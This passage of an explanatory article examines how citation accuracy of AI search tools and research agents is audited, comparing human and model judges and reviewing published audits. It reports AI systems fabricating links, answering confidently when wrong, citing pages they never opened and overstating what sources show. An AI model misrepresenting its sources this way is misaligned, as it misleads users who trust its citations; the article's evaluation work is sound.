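|---|---|---|
| Sentences graded | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same grade as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
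| Kappa | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| "No support", people | 35% | 31% |
| "No support", GPT-4o | 18% | 19% |
| Average score, people | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Average score, GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The rise from 56% to 72% may reflect anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer one has already seen. But the two groups of judgements covered different topics, so easier material could explain some of the rise. GPT-4o gave a similar mix of grades in both groups, which makes a large difference in difficulty less likely. A clean test would show people the model's grade for a random half of the sentences on each topic and hide it for the rest.

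People who saw GPT-4o's grades still disagreed with some of them. They gave lower scores than GPT-4o on average, and the share of sentences that GPT-4o graded "full" and people graded "none" went from 5.9% without the grades visible to 6.3% with them. Overall agreement rose partly because both graded many more sentences as partial. Even so, edited grades are a poor way to evaluate the model that suggested them, because its suggestions influenced them.

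Thakur and colleagues had another person grade, from scratch, 537 sentences on which GPT-4o and the NIST judges disagreed. Among the sentences that NIST had also judged from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the NIST judge 31%. Some NIST judges had overlooked statements in the middle or at the end of a passage. Others had apparently relied on what they already knew about the topic. GPT-4o sometimes ignored the end of a sentence or gave partial credit to a passage that was only on the same subject.

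Thakur and colleagues take this as evidence that a model can be a reliable alternative to human judges. That is a strong conclusion to base on one extra person, who also graded generously, marking half of the disputed sentences as fully supported. The finding does show that a single human judge working quickly isn't a gold standard.

They also had Llama 3.1 405B grade the disputed sentences. On those NIST had judged from scratch, its kappa was 0.60 with GPT-4o and −0.20 with the human judges. Two models can evidently share tendencies, so a second model is a weak substitute for a second person.

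To save money, the judges read only the first passage cited for each sentence. For c3 with its corrected citations, [2][3], they would have read only P2, so the best grade they could have given was partial.

### Later comparisons

In 2025 the same track used a newer model, GPT-OSS 120B, alongside NIST's judges on 17 topics. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the model can reliably stand in for people for ranking systems. However, the model was more lenient than people with nearly every system, and by varying amounts. People gave one system a weighted precision of 0.50 and another 0.41, while the model gave them 0.62 and 0.68, which reverses their order.

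Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, report a larger gap on news reports drawn from four languages. A sentence counted as supported only if each document it cited fully supported it on its own, a rule that the corrected c3 would fail. In the multilingual task, human judges found 64% of sentences supported for the system they scored highest, while an automatic judge built on Llama 3 gave it 93%. Another system scored 96% with the automatic judge and 56% with people. Lawrie and colleagues write that citation accuracy is quickly becoming a solved problem for systems with reasonable checks, but the automatic scores fit that claim much better than the human scores do.

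The track's human scores are partly automatic. A mistake in assigning the work left 7,961 of the 25,032 sentence–document pairs without a human grade, so GPT-5 Mini graded them. On 1,000 pairs that people had graded, its precision and recall were both about 81%. The organisers also recalculated the scores twice, once treating every missing grade as "supported" and once as "not supported". This is an easy way to check whether missing grades could change a conclusion. Here they could, because the ranking of systems by sentence support changed considerably when every missing grade was treated as "supported".

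Unclear writing accounts for some of the disagreement between people and models. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), researchers and a model agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim for 69% of claims, and they agreed on 75% of citations. In most of the disagreements, the model accepted a claim that the researchers had rejected. When the researchers left out one system whose claims were hard to interpret, agreement rose to 75% for claims and 81% for citations. The first stage of AIS would have caught many such claims before anyone graded them.

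A model can also agree closely with a careful expert. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between a model and a legal expert on citations in Chinese legal research reports. Both judged whether the cited law or case existed, whether the report represented it accurately and whether it applied. High agreement in one field doesn't guarantee high agreement in another, so each audit needs its own comparison between the model and an expert.

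### Correcting a model judge

A model judge can replace people for a rough ranking of systems that differ widely, or for choosing which citations a person should read first. If the audit has to report an actual rate, people need to grade a random subsample, which the auditor then uses to correct the model:

- **Corrected rate** = model's rate on all citations + (people's rate on the subsample − model's rate on the subsample)

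Suppose a model accepts 88% of a product's 2,000 citations. People grade a random 200 of them and accept 160, while the model accepted 176 of the same 200. The model's acceptance rate on the sample was 8 points too high, so the corrected rate for all 2,000 is 88% − 8% = 80%.

The margin of error now depends on how often the model and the people disagree. Suppose the model accepted 20 citations that people rejected and rejected 4 that people accepted. Labelling 2,000 citations automatically then reduces the margin from 5.5 points for the 200 human grades alone to about 4.7 for the corrected rate.

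When the rate is near 80%, the gain disappears once the model's grades differ from people's on more than about one citation in six. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, they differed on one in four. With that much disagreement, this simple correction would do worse than ignoring the model, although better versions give the model's grades less weight when they are unreliable.

Each system needs its own human-graded subsample. At TREC 2025, the model overrated one of the two systems above by 12 points and the other by 27, so applying the same correction to both would have left them in the wrong order. The subsample also needs the two-judge procedure, because the correction treats the human grades as correct, and any mistakes in them carry over to the corrected scores.

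### How readers use citations

An auditor opens every citation in the sample. Ordinary readers often decide whether to trust an answer without opening any.

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) showed people a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others were random. Participants reported more trust in answers that had citations, even random ones. Those who checked the citations reported less trust. Because participants chose whether to check, this may be because checking revealed problems, or because people who already doubted an answer were more likely to check.

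Wrong citations can raise users' trust, as correct ones do, so user ratings can't replace an audit. A product's logs can show how often users open citations, and therefore how many users rely on someone else having checked them.

More precise citations make checking faster. At the speeds measured in Guan's study, two judges grading 200 citations would need about three and a half hours with whole passages and one hour with the exact stretches of text in Guan's claim records. But a short extract can leave out context a judge needs, such as the name of the bridge in P4. Highlighting the extract within its passage keeps the context and is still fast to check.

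Highlighting can make readers more accurate, provided it includes the evidence against a claim. In the experiment by Chu and colleagues, highlighting both supporting and contradicting evidence helped people reject contradicted sentences. It also led them to keep 85.8% of the sentences that had only supporting evidence, a higher share than with the other displays, so it had not simply made people reject more. Highlighting only the supporting evidence did not help them spot conflicts. Judges in an audit could miss conflicts too if a support checker shows them only the sentences that support a claim.

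### Auditing influence

A judge can't tell from reading whether P1 influenced c1. Ozturk and Aydiner likewise hold that evidence of reliance must come from interventions, such as changing the source, and that auditors should report it separately. In one of their tests, all five answers followed the altered value in the source. They describe this as a partial observation because they had not completed the full protocol.

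An audit of influence starts from recorded knockout results. The record should list which passages the tester removed alone or together, how far the claim's probability fell each time, and how far it fell when the tester removed an unrelated passage. A person can then check the reasoning. If the record for c1 covers only the removal of P1, the judge should send the claim back for a test that removes P1 and P2 together.

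The record also needs the model's version, its settings and the full text of every answer. Running the test again later may give different results, even with settings meant to make the model repeat itself. Ozturk and Aydiner cite a case in which one prompt, run 1,000 times with randomness set to zero, produced 80 different outputs. If the developer has withdrawn the model, nobody can repeat the test, though a judge can still grade support from a saved copy of the source.

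## How accurate the citations of public systems are

In published audits, the share of correct citations in public AI systems ranges from about 30% to 90%. Much of this range comes from differences in what the auditors counted as an error, though the systems also differ in accuracy.

### Four search engines in 2023

In February and March 2023, Liu and colleagues put 1,450 queries to each of the four search engines in their audit. The queries included old Google searches, new questions from Reddit and essay questions from an Oxford entrance exam. Annotators found that citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences that needed a source (recall) and that 74.5% of the citations supported their sentences (precision).

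| Engine | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 68.7% | 72.7% |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% |
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% |

YouChat often left out citations altogether, which pulled the average recall down. The other three engines averaged 65%.

Recall also depended on the question. It was 63% for questions with a short answer in Wikipedia and 44% for the exam's essay questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that when a search finds no page that answers the question, the engine writes an answer anyway, with nothing to support it.

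### Identifying news articles

*AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by Columbia Journalism Review in March 2025, describes a test of eight AI search tools by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took an excerpt from each of 200 articles, ten from each of 20 publishers. They chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They gave every excerpt to every tool, for 1,600 queries in total, and asked it to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

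The tools got more than 60% of the queries wrong. They rarely declined to answer when they didn't know, and some of them made up links. The paid versions gave more confidently wrong answers than the free ones. A licensing deal between a publisher and an AI company did not guarantee accurate citations to that publisher's articles.

This is a hard test of finding a source, but it doesn't measure whether citations support claims. In ordinary use, a search tool retrieves a page first and writes from it, so it already has the page's address. The researchers also criticised tools for citing syndicated copies of articles. That matters to a publisher who loses the visit, but a copy supports a claim as well as the original does.

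### DeepTRACE

In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues audited public search engines and research agents through their websites in August 2025. They asked 303 questions, of which 168 were debate questions with a built-in slant, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?", and 135 came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology.

A program split each answer into statements and downloaded the sources. A language model then judged, one pair at a time, whether each source supported each statement. Citation accuracy was the share of citations whose source supported the statement. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the model's judgments had a correlation of 0.62 with theirs. The researchers left out the roughly 15% of web addresses that could not be read, usually because of a paywall or a missing page.

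The paper summarises citation accuracy as 40% to 80%. The highest score was 79.1%, for GPT-5's deep research mode. The lowest was 31.4%, for GPT-5 with ordinary web search, which is below that range.

Three of these companies were also in the 2023 audit. Bing's score fell from 89.5% to 65.8% and Perplexity's from 72.7% to 49.0%, while You.com's rose from 63.6% to 68.3%. The two studies used different questions and scoring, so the lower scores don't show that Bing and Perplexity got worse. The 2023 annotators gave credit when two citations supported a sentence only in combination, but DeepTRACE's judge did not. In addition, more than half of the DeepTRACE questions were slanted, which might make good sources harder to find.

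Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, which ranges from 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode to 97.5% for Perplexity's. I would not rely on these figures. For three of the seven systems in that table, the shares of unsupported statements and relevant statements add up to exactly 100%, although they measure different things. The researchers may have calculated one from the other by mistake. Perplexity's 97.5% is also hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58%, because any statement with a correct citation is supported. Both figures can be right only if most of the correct citations were on statements that the judge considered irrelevant.

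### Working links and unsupported facts

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, ran 14 models as research agents that searched the web and wrote reports with citations. They checked whether each link opened, then used a language model to judge whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it and whether it supported the sentence's facts. The table shows results for six of the models.

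| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

For all 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on topic, but the pages supported the facts in only 39% to 77% of checks. A reader who clicks a link and glances at the page will usually be reassured, even when the page doesn't contain the fact. The three open models did worse, and produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

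These scores are for models that the researchers ran in their own agent with their own instructions, not for the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps. The number of questions is unclear. Onweller and colleagues state that they used 130, but they report that one model succeeded on 83.3% of the questions. That is impossible with 130 questions, because 108 successes would be 83.1% and 109 would be 83.8%. All 14 success rates are possible with 30 questions or a multiple of 30.

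### Does more searching make citations worse?

In a second experiment, Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches, that two of the models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of checks that found support fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still on topic. The researchers conclude that the models suffer from information overload, because they find good sources but mix up the facts when there are too many.

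The researchers don't give the number of checks at each limit, but we can work out a minimum from the percentages. With Claude Opus 4.6 and a limit of 10, for example, 92.3% of links worked, 92.3% of pages were on topic and 74.4% supported the facts. It takes at least 39 checks to produce all three percentages. The table gives this minimum for every setting.

| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4: facts supported | Fewest checks possible | Claude Opus 4.6: facts supported | Fewest checks possible |
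|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 14 | 80.0% | 5 |
| 10 | 45.9% | 98 | 74.4% | 39 |
| 30 | 43.0% | 135 | 69.2% | 13 |
| 50 | 38.0% | 142 | 61.2% | 49 |
| 70 | 35.5% | 107 | 61.7% | 47 |
| 100 | 37.2% | 43 | 58.7% | 46 |
| 150 | 16.7% | 120 | 57.9% | 19 |

The real numbers may be larger. But if they are close to these minimums, Claude's drop from 4 out of 5 to 11 out of 19 could easily be chance. GPT-5.4's drop from 11 out of 14 to 20 out of 120 would be too big for chance if the checks were independent. They may not be, because the main experiment produced 2,159 checks for GPT-5.4, or about 72 per report if there were 30 questions. At that rate, each row of the table could come from one or two reports, and a single bad report could account for the 16.7%.

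The high relevance and low support could also result from how the program assigned citations to sentences. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program applied it to all the uncited sentences before it. For example, a model might write three sentences about the Harlow Bridge, on its opening, its closure and the £4 million approved in 2021, and put a single [3] at the end. The program would check all three against P3. They would all pass the topic check because P3 is about the right bridge. But P3 doesn't mention the opening or the closure, so only the sentence about the money would pass the fact check, even if the model had cited P3 only for that sentence. This would also explain the fall if longer searches led to reports with more uncited sentences before each citation, but Onweller and colleagues don't report how many there were.

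They also checked each source separately. The corrected citations for c3, [2][3], would both fail, because neither passage supports the claim alone. A model probably writes more sentences that combine sources when it has searched more, and this method would mark all of those as errors.

For the topic check, the researchers cut each source to its first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. They don't mention a cut for the fact check. If they made the same cut there, any fact further down the page would have counted as missing. The opening of a page is usually enough to show its topic but not to confirm a detail, so a cut would also produce high relevance and low support. The cut could explain the fall only if longer searches led the models to longer documents or to details deeper inside them.

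The judge may also have been too strict. Onweller and colleagues adjusted it after reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, but they don't report how often it agreed with people. In the test by Leung and colleagues described earlier, models rejected 18% to 47% of good citations. If 80% of an agent's citations were right, a judge that rejected good citations at those rates and caught every bad one would pass only 42% to 66% of the total. A strict judge would lower every score in the table, though, so it can't explain the fall unless the sentences also became harder to judge.

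Together, these problems leave the claim about information overload unproven. The experiment needs repeating with the same questions at every limit and with published counts. For each sentence, the checker should read together the full text of all the sources cited, and people should grade a sample in which each citation covers only its own sentence.

### Citing pages without reading them

Agents can also search more without reading more. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) found that agents seldom open the pages they cite. On 65 questions, GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of its cited pages and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked almost entirely from search excerpts, which had a median length of 585 characters. An agent that reads only an excerpt can find a page on the right topic but miss its information on the exact point. This would produce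 the same results as overload.

Singha Roy and colleagues measured how often a report's main conclusions go beyond its sources. For each conclusion, one model gathered supporting evidence from all the cited documents, and another looked for evidence that limited or contradicted the conclusion. A judge then scored the conclusion from 1 (well matched to the evidence) to 5, and the researchers treated scores of 3 or more as materially misleading. The table shows the range of results over four sets of questions.

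| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

Claude Opus 5.5 dates from September 2026, so the problem persists in recent models. But these rates don't measure how often citations are wrong. A conclusion can score badly even when all the pages cited for it support it, if it omits a condition that another source in the report adds. The judge may also be harsh, since a human annotator gave a score of 3 or more to only 62% of the conclusions that the judge scored that high.

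The researchers then had Luna and Sonnet 5 write their reports again from the full text of the pages they had cited, with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The share of misleading conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Giving the models only the full text or only the instructions helped much less.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) also supplied the full text, giving three tools 102 articles that mention a weather pattern called the Spanish plume. For each article, the tool had to provide a quotation with its page number and record how the article used the term. A program checked the quotations against the PDFs.

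| Tool | Quotations given | Copied exactly | Passing mentions mistaken for real discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 100 | 100 | 79% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 101 | 101 | 40% |
| NotebookLM | 101 | 94 | 77% |

Two of the tools never misquoted an article, but all three often misjudged how extensively an article covered the subject. When the tools wrote a review of the same articles, NotebookLM used only two direct quotations and cited both incorrectly. It gave the wrong page number for one and credited the other to an article that didn't contain it. The second quotation came from a referee's comment on the manuscript.

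### Health questions

A 2025 study of medical answers by Wu and colleagues, as summarised by Al Kalbani and colleagues, found that the cited sources did not fully support 50% to 90% of responses, depending on the model. With GPT-4o and web search, about 30% of individual statements lacked support. In the clinical study by Zhang and colleagues, the six newer models shown earlier had full support for 25% to 78% of their claims, and low scores often came from quoting too little.

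*Sources of Truth* (Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues, 2026) examines which sources people see when they ask about mental health. In June and July 2026, the researchers put 20 English questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Google's AI Overview, and three of the questions in six other languages. They recorded 15,942 citations in 1,140 responses.

In English, government sites and commercial health sites each received 22.6% of the citations, and academic sources received 21.6%. Ten web domains received 43.6% of the total, so an error on one of those sites could reach many users. ChatGPT gave no citations in 14.5% of its responses across all languages and in a third of its responses in Twi, a language of Ghana. Adding "List your Sources." to a question barely changed the kinds of sources cited.

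Nguyen and colleagues didn't check whether the pages supported the answers, but some clearly could not have. A question about anxiety medication produced a link to Wikipedia's article on mayonnaise next to a dozen links to the Mayo Clinic. Another, about diagnosing depression, produced a link to a fragrance company that shares the initials DSM with the standard manual of mental disorders. In both cases the irrelevant source had a name similar to a relevant one, as in citing the Marlow Bridge for the Harlow Bridge.

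### Why the percentages can't be ranked

Suppose a model wrote the Harlow Bridge answer as four sentences, one per claim, with the corrected citations: [1] for c1, [2] for c2, [2][3] for c3 and none for c4. The table shows how three of the audits would score those four citations.

| Audit | When a citation counts as correct | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | It supports the sentence alone, or is part of a group that does when no single source is enough | 4/4 |
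| Narayanan Venkit and colleagues | It supports the statement alone | 2/4 |
| Onweller and colleagues | It supports all the facts in the sentence alone | 2/4 |

The same answer gets 100% or 50% depending on the rule for c3. c4 has no citation, so it doesn't count as an error in any of these scores. The Tow Center's test can't be applied to this answer, because its task was to identify an article from an excerpt.

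Whether auditors count statements or responses matters just as much. If 30% of statements lack support and errors are independent, a response with five statements has a 17% chance (0.7⁵) of being fully supported. An auditor could truthfully report that 30% of statements lack support or that 83% of responses contain at least one unsupported statement. In practice, errors tend to cluster in the same responses, which lowers the second figure.

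The questions also differ. Liu and colleagues found that recall differed by almost 20 points between simple factual questions and essay questions, with the same engines and annotators. That difference is as large as many of the gaps between systems in later audits.

No developer's models did best on every measure. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best fact-check score of the 14 models, well above GPT-5.4. In the clinical study, GPT-5.4's quotations fully supported twice as many claims as those of Claude Opus 5, and the two GPT-5.6 models overstated their conclusions less often than Claude Opus 5.5. A ranking is reliable only within one audit and for the task that audit tested.

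### ChatGPT and the OpenAI API

Many researchers test models through an API, an interface for other programs, because this is easier to automate than testing a consumer app. Their results apply to the app only if it behaves like the API.

*Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the pages that ChatGPT and OpenAI's API cited for 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese. Between March and July 2026, the researchers ran each question 20 times on each system, with both sets of runs inside the same three days. They then combined the pages each system cited across its 20 runs into one list and counted how many pages appeared on both systems' lists.

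| Model | Match | API's citations that ChatGPT also cited | ChatGPT's citations that the API also cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | Same page | 16% | 12% |
| GPT-5.3 | Same site | 28% | 23% |
| GPT-5.5 | Same page | 23% | 13% |
| GPT-5.5 | Same site | 41% | 24% |

The researchers found only 26% to 28% of the pages ChatGPT cited, even after adding every page the API had retrieved and five pages of Google results.

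Part of the mismatch occurs because ChatGPT often retrieves different pages when it answers the same question again. Of the pages it retrieved, 41% to 45% appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Jiang and colleagues also counted extra pages that ChatGPT attaches to a citation but doesn't always display separately, while the API listed only direct citations. This makes the API look less complete than it would if they had counted only the citations that users see.

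*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) found even less overlap, though with only three runs per question. The researchers put 401 multiple-choice questions about safety and social bias to GPT-5.3 Instant through ChatGPT and through the API. With search on, the two shared 4% of their cited pages and 7% of their cited sites. The researchers didn't subtract the variation between repeated runs within ChatGPT or within the API, so the low overlap can't be attributed entirely to the difference between the two.

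A comparison in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) does include such a baseline. It used 651 questions, sent to OpenAI and Google models through their APIs, and checked the citations against a collection of earlier answers. Of the pages cited through the APIs, 59% had appeared in answers collected over the previous 14 days. The collection repeated its own pages at a rate of 65%, which is only slightly higher. Pooling many answers over two weeks makes a match more likely, which may be why the 59% is so much higher than the figures from other comparisons.

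None of these studies checked whether the cited pages supported the answers. ChatGPT and the API could cite entirely different pages, yet their citations could support the answers equally often. An API audit can give a sound support rate for the API, but that rate may not hold for the app, and the audit can't establish which sources ChatGPT's users see. The same limit applies to the figures from Onweller and colleagues, which come from a custom agent, but Liu and colleagues and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues collected their answers from the public websites.

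Auditors who test the app may not know which model they are testing. Nguyen and colleagues point out that developers don't disclose which model serves free users who are logged out. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, two ChatGPT sessions switched to a different model after 14 and 16 runs, so an auditor has to check which model wrote each answer. As a compromise, the auditor can put a few hundred questions to both the app and the API in the same week and grade the citations by the same rules. If the support rates are similar, the auditor can use the cheaper API for the rest of the audit and repeat the comparison whenever the developer changes the model.
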